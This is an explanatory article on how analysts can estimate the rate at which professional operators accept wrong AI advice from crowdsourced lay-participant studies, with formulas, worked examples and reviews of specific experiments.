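# Using crowdsourced studies of AI advice to estimate the error rates of professional operators

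## What crowd studies measure and what an operator estimate needs

AI advice is a recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept or reject before making the final decision. For example, software marks a region of a scan as a likely tumour, and a radiologist decides whether to order a biopsy. In a power plant, a monitoring system proposes a diagnosis, and the shift supervisor decides which procedure to follow. To assess the risk of such an arrangement, an analyst needs to know how often the professional will follow wrong advice. Researchers have rarely measured this among professionals, but they have often measured it among lay people, whom they recruit online and pay a few dollars to do a short task with an AI adviser. An analyst who needs a figure for professionals therefore often has to start from one for lay people and decide how far to trust it.

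### The number a risk assessment needs

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of engineering methods for estimating how often people fail at specified tasks, so that a risk assessment can include human failures as well as equipment failures. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error on a defined task. In a hypothetical set of simulator records, operators had to read a pump's flow rate 2,000 times and misread it 6 times, so the HEP is 6/2,000, or 0.003. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as training, stress or time pressure, that an HRA method uses to adjust an HEP. If the method multiplies the HEP by 5 for severe time pressure, the HEP for the same reading under that pressure is 0.015.

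Accepting wrong advice fits this scheme well enough. Each case with wrong advice is an opportunity, and each wrong final decision in such a case is an error. The analyst lacks the count for professional operators, meaning people who have trained for the task, do it as a job (often under licence) and are accountable for the result.

Records of professional operators accumulate slowly. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes one of the larger efforts to collect them, by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Over three years the institute gathered 165 training records from licensed operators in simulators of fully digital control rooms, with 5 to 12 runs of each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios include ruptured steam generator tubes, loss of coolant and, in one case, failure of the computerised procedure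 system, but none of their titles mentions a system that recommends the wrong action. Subject experts then had to review the audio and video to find the operators' errors. Idaho National Laboratory supplements operator data with data from college students on simplified simulators, because students are, as Park and colleagues put it, "much more readily available". Nuclear engineers therefore already use stand-ins for operators, though the laboratory presents the student data as a complement to operator data, not a replacement.

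### A crowd study from start to finish

A crowd study is an experiment whose participants are lay people recruited and paid through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. In a common task, participants see a few facts about a person from US census records, such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours, and judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The records usually come from the Adult Income dataset, a public file of 48,842 records from the 1994 census. The file contains the true answer for everyone in it, so researchers can mark each decision right or wrong and train a model on the file to act as the adviser. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports an early use of this task, with 72 participants from Mechanical Turk.

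In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a crowd study with all the usual parts. They recruited 270 US residents aged 21 to 60 through CloudResearch's Connect platform and paid each $6 for an expected half hour. A written tutorial explained the task, the eight facts in each profile and how income varied with each fact. Participants had to answer a check question correctly to continue. They then judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with the AI and 40 more alone. They were right 64% of the time on average without help.

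For the middle block, the researchers picked profiles so that the AI was right on 32 of the 40. Of the 270 participants, 90 set a slider to show their answer and how sure they were of it, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then set the slider again for their final answer. For another 90, the software took whichever answer came with more confidence, the person's or the AI's. For the remaining 90, the AI's answer was always final. An analyst studying whether people accept advice can use only the 90 who made the final decision themselves, and half of those learned the correct answer after every case, which people at work do not always do.

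Participants could also earn a $2 bonus for each block in which they got more than 90% of answers right. Accepting every piece of advice gave exactly 80%. The bonus in the middle block required 37 correct answers, so a participant who accepted all of the AI's correct advice still had to catch at least five of its eight errors. That was hard for people who got 64% right on their own.

The 90 participants also each received wrong advice about the same eight people in a census file, so their 720 decisions on wrong advice cover only eight cases. If those eight profiles were unusually misleading, the measured error rate is too high, and recruiting more participants would not correct it.

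Session length, pay and training differ across studies. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a much shorter session, in which each of 447 Prolific participants judged 15 profiles from a pool of about 500. Participants earned $1.20, plus $1.00 if their accuracy exceeded 85%, and the median participant worked for 9.3 minutes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 participants from the Japanese platform Lancers, divided them among three prediction tasks, and paid them $5.50 for about 50 minutes. Participants had to get full marks on a quiz about the procedure, then did three practice cases with the answers shown, then 50 cases with advice that was right 70% of the time. Those in the income task worked in Japanese and judged Americans of 1994, as the instructions told them. Because the experiment was about panels of AI advisers, only 30 people did the income task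 with a single adviser.

The format has changed little with newer records and newer AI. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an income task on census data from 2018. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a large language model.

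Researchers exclude participants who seem careless before computing results. Tsuchiya and Baba dropped 17 of 365 people, who had either failed attention checks and worked very fast or answered mechanically. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) excluded more, reducing 284 recruits to 233. One of its rules removed anyone who, at least three times, first agreed with the AI and then switched to the opposite answer. Such switching may well be a sign of random clicking, but when the AI was right, it is also the kind of error these studies are meant to count, so the rule lowers the measured error rate. Safety analysts cannot remove operators from a control room on the same grounds, so they need to know which participants a study excluded before using its numbers.

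### What counts as relying on advice

Four rates summarise how a person does with and without an adviser. The right-hand column gives invented results for one participant who judges 40 cases alone and 40 with advice.

| Quantity | Definition | Invented participant |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate | Share of cases a person gets wrong without AI advice | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| AI accuracy (*a*) | Share of cases in which the advice is right | 32 of 40 (80%) |
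| Overreliance rate (*o*) | Share of wrong-advice cases in which the final decision is also wrong | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Underreliance rate (*u*) | Share of right-advice cases in which the final decision is wrong | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |

The overreliance rate is thus a human error probability (HEP) for the task of making a correct decision despite wrong advice. A short formula combines it with the other rates to give an overall error rate.

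Published studies do not all use "overreliance" in this sense. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) does, defining overreliance as following incorrect advice and underreliance as not following correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this the traditional view and found it in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Another 10 covered only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice disagreed. In those studies, "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer. The argument for these narrower measures is that the AI has not changed the mind of someone who was already wrong and then receives the same wrong answer from it. A risk assessment still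 has to count that wrong decision, so *o* is the more useful rate for this purpose, provided it is not read as the harm caused by the advice.

The same behaviour can produce very different figures depending on the measure. Li and colleagues define over-reliance as the percentage of tasks in which the first answer is right, the AI is wrong and the final answer is wrong. Suppose the invented participant in the table started with the right answer in two of the five cases that ended with a wrong answer. Over-reliance by this definition is then 5% (two of the 40 tasks), while *o* is 62.5%.

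Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a dose, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice. The usual formula divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the distance between the first estimate and the advice (Campagner et al., 2026). A person who first says 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person keeps their first estimate and 1 if they fully adopt the advice.

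Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency in people to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Under the narrower definition, it is only one possible cause of a high *o*, because a person can check everything carefully and still fail to see that the advice is wrong.

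### Why the participants are lay people

Cost is one reason researchers use crowd workers. If all 447 people in the income task of *From Text to Trust* had earned the bonus, their pay would have totaled about $983. Crowd studies are also fast, since each participant needs only minutes and no employer has to release anyone from a shift. Sample size may matter most. A power analysis in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* calculated that a comparison of four conditions needed 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Recruiting that many people is routine on Prolific. By contrast, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers who used an AI scoring tool at work for *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*. Such interviews can reveal things about a workplace that an income task can't, but they don't yield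 an error rate.

The same practical limits shape the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues chose income prediction partly because it needs little special knowledge. In an earlier survey of work up to 2021, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) concluded that the availability of datasets drove the choice of tasks. They called the $50,000 threshold used in income prediction outdated and somewhat arbitrary. More importantly for a safety analyst, they found that most of the studies used tasks from fields such as justice, medicine and finance, many of which call for expertise, but that "experts are seldom the subjects of study". They wrote that it was unclear whether results from crowd workers would hold for judges or doctors.

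The imbalance remained five years later. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept the 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty of the 22 used novices. The average study had 309 participants, and about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. Seven studies simulated the AI. Half of the 22 papers listed the use of lay people or irrelevant tasks as a limitation. In a second review from the same year, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research in human-computer interaction largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decision-making scenarios.

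These reviews draw mostly on one research community, and 22 papers is a small base. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies from the neighbouring literature on systems that explain their output. There, by contrast, 35 of the 57 studies that reported what participants knew about the subject matter used domain experts, so researchers can recruit professionals. But 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and many may have had no reason to count errors under wrong advice. Experts seem to be rarest in the studies that produce the rates an HRA needs.

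### Four suspected obstacles

People who doubt that crowd results apply to professionals usually point to one of four differences: expertise, incentives, stakes or familiarity with the task. A reactor operator has trained for the job and holds a licence, whereas a participant in the income task has read a tutorial. Crowd workers earn a flat fee and perhaps a dollar or two for accuracy, while professionals have a salary and a career to protect. A wrong decision about a scan or an alarm may hurt someone, unlike a wrong guess about a census record from 1994. The operator may also have done the task every working day for years, but the participant first saw it that day.

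*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) combines several of these differences in the claim that people with no stake, interest or experience in a task put in less effort, and so do not behave as the real users would. It is hard to tell from a direct comparison which difference produced a gap in error rates between licensed operators and crowd workers, because the two groups differ in all four respects at once.

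## Extracting an error rate from a published study

An analyst needs *o* and *u* from the crowd study before comparing crowd workers with operators, but many papers do not report them. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 gave a figure for over-reliance and only 8 gave one for under-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 reported how often people switched to its answer. Reporting is probably worse in the wider literature, because Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

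### Four measures that are not error probabilities

Accuracy is the share of all final decisions that are right. It combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, and the researchers choose the proportion of each. If they give the same people more wrong advice, accuracy will usually fall. The denominator of a human error probability for wrong advice should therefore include only cases where the advice was wrong.

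An agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, does not determine an error rate. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person agrees with it in 80. If the 20 disagreements fall on the 20 wrong recommendations, the person makes no errors. If they all fall on right recommendations, the person makes 40 errors, 20 by accepting wrong advice and 20 by rejecting right advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It then separately calculates how much performance people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little and how much they lose by failing to tell the cases apart.

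The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's answer, out of those in which their first answer differed from it. Someone who disagrees with the AI ten times and switches five times has a switch fraction of 50%, whether the switches corrected errors or introduced them. The fraction excludes cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

An average weight of advice isn't enough to calculate an error rate. An analyst needs the individual answers and a tolerance for error. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg, every participant first says 100, and the AI recommends 140. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone settled on 120, or that half moved to 140 and half stayed at 100. If anything up to 125 mg is acceptable, the error rate is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. If the limit is 110 mg, the first rate rises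 to 100% and the second stays at 50%.

The formula behind each measure's name is also worth checking. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice, so a weight of 0.5 would come out as 2. Its formula for over-reliance counts only right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides that count by all cases of initial disagreement. Those cases include many in which the AI was right, so the result is not *o*.

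### The error formula

Wrong advice makes up a share 1 − *a* of the cases, and people get a share *o* of those wrong. Right advice makes up a share *a*, and people get a share *u* of those wrong. Adding the two kinds of error gives the overall error rate:

P(error) = (1 − *a*)·*o* + *a*·*u*

For the invented participant in the previous section, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.225, which matches the 9 errors in 40 cases.

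A paper that gives only *a* and the overall error rate leaves one equation with two unknowns. If it also gives agreement, and the task has just two possible answers, an analyst can solve for both. Write *E* for the overall error rate and *g* for agreement. People agree with the AI when they accept wrong advice or accept right advice, so *g* = (1 − *a*)·*o* + *a*·(1 − *u*). Combining this with the error formula gives:

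*o* = (*g* + *E* − *a*) / 2(1 − *a*)

*u* = (*E* − *g* + *a*) / 2*a*

The invented participant agreed with the AI in 33 of 40 cases, so *g* is 0.825. Then *o* = (0.825 + 0.225 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.625, as it should be. The method is sensitive to rounding when the AI is very accurate. At *a* = 0.95, a rounding error of one percentage point in *g* changes *o* by ten points. The method also fails when there are more than two possible answers, since a person can then reject wrong advice and choose another wrong answer. The error formula still holds in that case.

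### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

The experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) shows how much can go wrong without *o* and *u*. It recruited 225 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and gave each one of three tasks: judging whether a review of a Chicago hotel came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent it, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or identifying birds from ten species. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned $2 for about 15 minutes.

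In each task, 25 people worked alone and 25 saw an AI's recommendation. Another 25 saw the recommendation and, on ten cases, a warning about how often the AI was right on cases of that type. The researchers scripted the AI so that everyone who saw its recommendations saw the same number of mistakes. It was wrong on 1 of 20 ordinary cases, 3 of 5 cases from one difficult group and 4 of 5 from another. In the bird task, the difficult groups were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. The AI was right on 22 of 30 cases, or 73%, in all three tasks.

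*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) includes this experiment in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. For hotel reviews, it reports an accuracy of 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI alone and 69% for people with the AI. For birds, the corresponding figures are 81%, 73% and 90%.

The 69% and 90% probably come from the participants who also saw the warnings, because Cabrera and colleagues found a significant overall gain only in that condition. For reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 6 to 22 points, with a midpoint of 14, which exactly matches the rise from 55% to 69%. For birds, the interval ran from 0 to 16 points, with a midpoint close to the nine-point rise. On satellite images, where people alone were already about 90% accurate, neither version of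 the AI produced a significant overall gain. An analyst who wants a rate for plain AI advice should not take it from these two totals.

Even for the condition they do describe, the totals leave *o* open. With reviews, people made errors in 31% of cases, so 0.31 = 0.27*o* + 0.73*u*. The table gives three solutions and the overall error rate that each would produce with a much better AI, if *o* and *u* stayed the same. (They may not, since people may behave differently when AI errors are rare.)

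| Overreliance rate (*o*) | Underreliance rate (*u*) | Total error, AI right 73% of the time | Total error, AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.055 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 31% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.42 | 31% | 42% |

Every value of *o* from 0 to 1 fits the published total. If participants accepted all wrong advice, the predicted error rate with the better AI is 6%, but if they accepted half of it, the predicted rate is 24%. A study that reports only totals like these can't be used for this purpose.

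The bird total is a little more informative. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases, but people using it made errors in only 10%. Even if all their errors followed wrong advice, *o* could be at most 0.10/0.27, or 0.37. Any overall error rate below the AI's own puts an upper limit on *o*. But with an AI that is right 99% of the time, the bird total is still consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.4% to 14%.

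Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it than people who are worse than the AI. That would explain the contrast between the bird and review tasks, but the warnings may also have contributed. Someone who can recognise the woodpecker can act on a warning that the AI is often wrong, but Cabrera and colleagues suspect that review participants did not know what to do with such a warning.

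The original paper also compares accuracy separately for ordinary and difficult cases, which narrows the answer for reviews somewhat. On the 20 ordinary reviews, people with advice and warnings beat people alone by 10 to 31 points, with a midpoint of about 20.5. If people alone got 55% of the ordinary reviews right, as they did overall, then people with advice and warnings got about 75.5% right and 24.5% wrong. The AI was wrong on one of these 20 reviews, so 0.245 = 0.05*o* + 0.95*u*. Solving this with the equation for the total gives *o* of about 0.53 and *u* of about 0.23.

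That puts reviews near the middle row of the table, but the estimate is imprecise, because the ends of the confidence interval give values of *o* from about 0.17 to 0.89. The calculation also treats the 31% as exact and assumes that people had the same *o* and *u* on ordinary and difficult reviews. Counting the errors directly is far better when the raw data are available.

### Errors people would have made anyway

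Some of the errors included in *o* would have happened without any advice. To see how many, an analyst compares *o* with the unaided error rate on the same cases. If *o* is 0.60 and people working alone get 20% of those cases wrong, the advice raised the error rate by 40 percentage points. The advice made no difference to the error rate if people working alone get 60% wrong.

The unaided error rate used for comparison has to come from the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, because those cases may also be unusually hard for people. If they are, an unaided error rate averaged over all cases would be too low and make the advice look more harmful than it was.

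The difficult groups in Cabrera and colleagues' study come close to the right comparison. In the woodpecker group, where the AI was wrong on four of five images, people who saw its recommendations without a warning were significantly less accurate than people who worked alone, so the advice misled people who could tell the two species apart. The AI was also wrong on four of five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, but accuracy on those reviews did not differ significantly between people with and without its recommendations. The participants who accepted wrong advice about the reviews may mostly have been wrong anyway. However, with 25 people per condition and five cases each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

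Which figure to use depends on the question. If a plant is already committed to installing the AI and the analyst wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will lead to a wrong decision, the answer is *o*. If the question is whether to install the AI, the analyst needs the change in the error rate both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and that it raises the error rate by 40 points when it is wrong and lowers it by 10 points when it is right. It then adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 points of error and removes 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the overall error rate falls by 5 points. The plant might still reject the AI if the errors it adds are much more dangerous than the ones it prevents.

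Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, which gives another way to separate the errors. The advice caused an error when a person first answered correctly, saw wrong advice and changed to a wrong answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists three names for this: over-reliance, incorrect AI reliance and detrimental over-reliance.

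Studies of this kind often report relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. For a two-answer task, an analyst can calculate *o* from this figure and the share of first answers that were wrong. Suppose 35% of first answers on the wrong-advice cases were wrong, and relative self-reliance was 0.70. Almost all of the 35% will stay wrong, because the AI's advice agrees with them. People change 30% of the other 65% to the wrong answer, which adds 19.5 points. So *o* is about 0.545, and only 0.195 of it comes from changed answers. If 60% of the first answers had been wrong, the same relative self-reliance would give an *o* of 0.72. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, so the share of wrong first answers may overstate how often they would err alone.

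### What participants knew about the AI

A high *o* does not show that people reasoned badly. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely, which is a good decision even if the day stays dry. To call a decision biased, researchers have to compare it with the best decision the person could have made from the available information, and the person must have had enough information to work out what that decision was.

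Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, 7 in every condition and 3 in some conditions. Another 4 were described too vaguely to tell. Only 7 of the 39 scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay.

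Among studies that did give people enough information in principle, a common fault was to state an accuracy for the AI that differed from the one people then experienced. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, which is too recent to be in the sample, has the same mismatch. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right only 73% of the time, because matching the claim would have made the task too long. Suppose a review participant would be right 55% of the time alone, believes the 90% figure, and can't tell which recommendations are wrong. This person does best to accept all of them, which gives an *o* of 1. That would be a sensible response to a false statement, but it would be little evidence of how an operator would behave with the AI's true accuracy in the manual.

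Cabrera and colleagues reasonably argue that the mismatch should not affect their comparison between conditions, since it was the same with and without the warnings. A risk assessment, however, depends on the value of *o* itself, which the false statement may well have changed. Analysts should therefore record the stated accuracy, the actual accuracy and any feedback that participants received next to each value of *o*.

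The audit does not invalidate the error counts in the other 29 studies, because a wrong final decision is wrong whatever the person knew. But it weakens explanations of those errors, and an analyst needs an explanation to judge whether people with different information would make the same errors. The audit is also limited because it covers older papers from one survey, and because two of its authors divided the coding and discussed only the difficult cases together.

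### Participants who do not read the cases

Some participants click through a task without reading it, and their effect on *o* depends on how they click. Suppose a share *c* of participants accept every recommendation unread, and write *o\** for the overreliance rate of everyone else. The copiers are wrong every time the AI is wrong, so the observed rate is:

*o* = *c* + (1 − *c*)·*o\**

If the observed *o* is 0.50 and 20% of participants are copiers, then *o\** = (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.375. Copiers also never reject right advice, so they lower the observed *u*. An observed *u* of 0.20 becomes 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the participants who did the task properly.

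In a two-answer task, participants who click at random are wrong half the time whatever the AI recommends, which pulls both rates towards 0.50. If 20% of participants click at random, an observed *o* of 0.50 needs no correction, 0.30 is corrected to 0.25, and 0.70 is corrected to 0.75. With ten possible answers, random clickers are wrong 90% of the time, so the same 20% share means an observed 0.50 is corrected to 0.40.

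It is hard to find out how many participants were careless. Cabrera and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rating above 98%, yet 13 of the 225 (6%) failed a question about which step of the study they were on. Tsuchiya and Baba excluded a similar share of their recruits. These figures leave out careless participants who passed the checks, since a person can know which step they are on and still copy every recommendation.

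Cabrera and colleagues also removed three people whose accuracy was below 10%, about what random clicking would produce on the bird and satellite tasks. This check doesn't work for the reviews, where random clicking would get about 50% right, close to the 55% average for people working alone. Someone who always copied the AI's advice would get 73% right and look like one of the better participants. Response times did not help much either. They varied widely and had many outliers, probably because Mechanical Turk workers often take breaks or look for other tasks partway through.

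If the raw data are public, an analyst can count the participants who accepted every recommendation. This count is a rough upper limit on the number who copied the AI throughout, because some of them may have read every case and trusted the AI. A researcher designing a new study can get a better estimate by including a few recommendations so plainly wrong that anyone who reads the case will reject them.

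Whether to exclude the copiers is a separate question, since operators may also sometimes accept advice unread, perhaps late in a quiet shift. Keeping both 0.375 and 0.50 is safer unless there is evidence that the copying was specific to the crowd setting.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

Participants can now also give the case to a chatbot and submit its answer. The measured decision then reflects two AI systems and very little human judgement. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a series of surveys with 250 participants in total, found signs of language-model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The countermeasures it tested, which included asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, reduced language-model use but did not necessarily improve the data.

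*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of AI assistance ranged from 0% to 35%. Those estimates relied on participants' own admissions or on detection tools that often disagreed. To measure it more directly, the team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, then matched ChatGPT histories donated earlier by 408 weekly users to the studies those users had completed. They concluded that AI-assisted submissions are rare and highly concentrated, and that researchers routinely approve them. AI agents that complete a study with no human involved make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Xu and Malkin found none in their surveys.

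The direct evidence from Prolific deserves more weight than the older estimates, and it suggests that chatbots are a minor problem there. But an analyst should be wary of any recent Mechanical Turk study unless it included a check for chatbot use. Cabrera and colleagues' study was probably too early to be affected, because it appeared in April 2023, only months after the release of ChatGPT.

Screening for answers from language models remains weak. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 of whom had noticed such answers. Five of the 44 used automated detection tools, and nine found out because workers told them. When they found these answers, 25 excluded them and 6 kept them with no special treatment. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but a participant who chooses between two buttons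 types nothing, so the best available check does not work for most studies of AI advice. The published rates also come largely from surveys and written answers, and may not hold for a task that takes a few seconds per click.

Chatbot use can bias *o* in the opposite direction from copying. Suppose 20% of participants follow a chatbot that is wrong on 10% of the cases in which the experiment's AI is wrong. They will reject most of the wrong advice and make the group look more careful than it was. The table shows the rates implied for everyone else by an observed *o* of 0.50 and *u* of 0.20, depending on what the 20% did. The last row assumes that the chatbot is also wrong on 10% of the right-advice cases.

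| What 20% of participants did | *o* for everyone else | *u* for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the advice unread | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Clicked at random between two answers | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Clicked at random among ten answers | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Followed a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.225 |

If a task has two possible answers and up to 20% of participants behaved in one of these ways, the *o* of the people who did the work themselves could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.60. Without evidence about which behaviour occurred, an analyst should use that range, because correcting to a single figure could move the estimate in the wrong direction.

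## Comparing the experimental task with the operator's task

After obtaining *o* and *u* for lay people, the analyst compares the task those people did with the operator's task. The table lists seven features to compare and how the operator's rates are likely to change when the two tasks differ in the usual way.

| Feature | How the operator's task usually differs | Expected effect on the operator's rates |
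|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Months or years of practice instead of a tutorial | Lower *o* and *u* |
| Unaided skill | The operator can often see from the case itself that advice is wrong | Lower *o* and *u* |
| AI errors | Rare instead of one case in three or four | Higher *o*, lower *u* |
| Feedback | Late, partial or absent | *o* depends less on how accurate the AI has been |
| Time pressure | Less time to check the advice | Probably higher *o* |
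| Other information | Separate instruments, records and colleagues | Lower *o*, if the other sources do not fail with the AI |
| Length of exposure | Long runs of right advice | Higher *o*, lower *u* |

A radiologist's skill should make *o* lower than it is for a crowd worker, but an AI that is almost always right should make it higher. An analyst therefore can't tell from training alone whether the crowd figure is too high or too low.

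### Skill and familiarity

Lie detection is a useful extreme case because people have almost no skill at it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which lay people did no better than chance at telling truths from lies, and experience in jobs such as policing did not significantly help.

For *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) collected 1,640 truthful and false answers about people's plans. An algorithm alone classified them with 69% accuracy. When human judges saw the algorithm's classifications and could overrule them, accuracy fell to chance. When the judges could only adjust the classifications within set limits, they did not improve on the algorithm's accuracy.

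In a two-answer task, someone who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts both equally often. If they accept a share *p* of all advice, then *o* = *p* and *u* = 1 − *p*, so the two rates add up to 1. A low *o* from a lie-detection study may therefore mean only that people rejected a lot of advice, right and wrong alike. A quick check for any crowd study is to compute 1 − *o* − *u*, which is the share of right advice people accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. It is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart and 1 for someone who never errs. For the hotel reviews, where *o* was roughly 0.53 and *u* roughly 0.23, it is about 0.24.

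Loconte and colleagues gave each of 373 Prolific participants ten written statements about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines, along with an invented AI's verdicts. The AI and the participants used the same scale, from −50 (a lie, with high confidence) to +50 (true, with high confidence). The more confident the AI was, the further participants departed from its verdict, especially for statements it rated as lies. When the AI was right 89% of the time, participants' final answers separated truths from lies less well than its verdicts did, with an area under the curve of 0.76 compared with 0.90 for the AI (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

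A participant can depart a long way from the AI's verdict and still accept it, although the paper's title calls these departures rejections. On average, participants ended 19.4 points above the AI when it called a statement a lie and about 5 points below it when it called a statement true. These averages are roughly what would result if everyone halved the AI's score and then added 7 points towards "true". Under that rule, a score of −45 leads to an answer of about −15, which is 30 points away but still on the "lie" side, while a score of −5 leads to about +5, which is only 10 points away but on the "true" side. People may therefore have accepted confident accusations more often than hesitant ones, but an analyst would need the individual answers to check.

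The lean towards "true" is the one result here that could plausibly apply to a trained operator. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. An operator may be similarly reluctant to shut down a plant on an AI's recommendation, which would raise *u* when the recommendation is right and lower *o* when it is wrong. The size of the lean in operators would need to be measured separately, because accusing a stranger in an online task has very few consequences.

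The participants' inability to tell right advice from wrong should not carry over to an operator with real diagnostic cues, such as a pressure reading that contradicts the AI's diagnosis. It may still apply when those cues are missing or come from the same faulty sensor as the advice. The police results suggest that professionals may also lack useful cues. An analyst should check that operators outperform lay people when neither group has the AI before assuming that operators will catch more of its errors.

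*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 31 students on greyscale X-ray images of bags. Half the bags contained a gun or a knife, and the screeners were clearly better than the students at finding them. Half of each group could use an aid that was right 75% of the time. It never missed a target, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object.

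Because the aid never missed a target, all of its "no target" messages were right. Screeners overrode 4% of these messages and students overrode 12%, so on this kind of advice the professionals' *u* was about a third of the students'. Screeners also agreed with more of the aid's alarms, 76% against 58%. These percentages combine true and false alarms, so they do not show that false alarms misled screeners more often. People who are good at finding guns will agree with more true alarms whatever they think of the aid.

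This kind of skill takes time to build. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, whose detection improved quickly over about the first 50 hours of computer-based training and slowly after that. A crowd worker who has read a tutorial and done three practice cases has barely begun this learning. When practice helps this much, both *o* and *u* from a crowd study are likely to be too high for operators, all else being equal.

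### How often the AI is wrong

The largest difference between the two tasks is often how frequently the AI errs. In van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 Prolific participants looked at X-rays of limbs and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice labelled as coming from an AI was wrong on 36% of 196 images, so each participant saw about 70 wrong AI recommendations in less than half an hour. Participants agreed with 26% of wrong advice and 82% of right advice, which gives an *o* of 0.26 and a *u* of 0.18. These figures also include advice labelled as coming from other people, but the label made no clear difference to agreement. The researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see, which probably lowered both rates.

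Researchers make advice wrong this often so that they can collect enough decisions on wrong advice. If an AI erred in 1% of cases and each participant judged 50 cases, a study would need 1,440 participants to collect the 720 such decisions that Li and colleagues got from 90.

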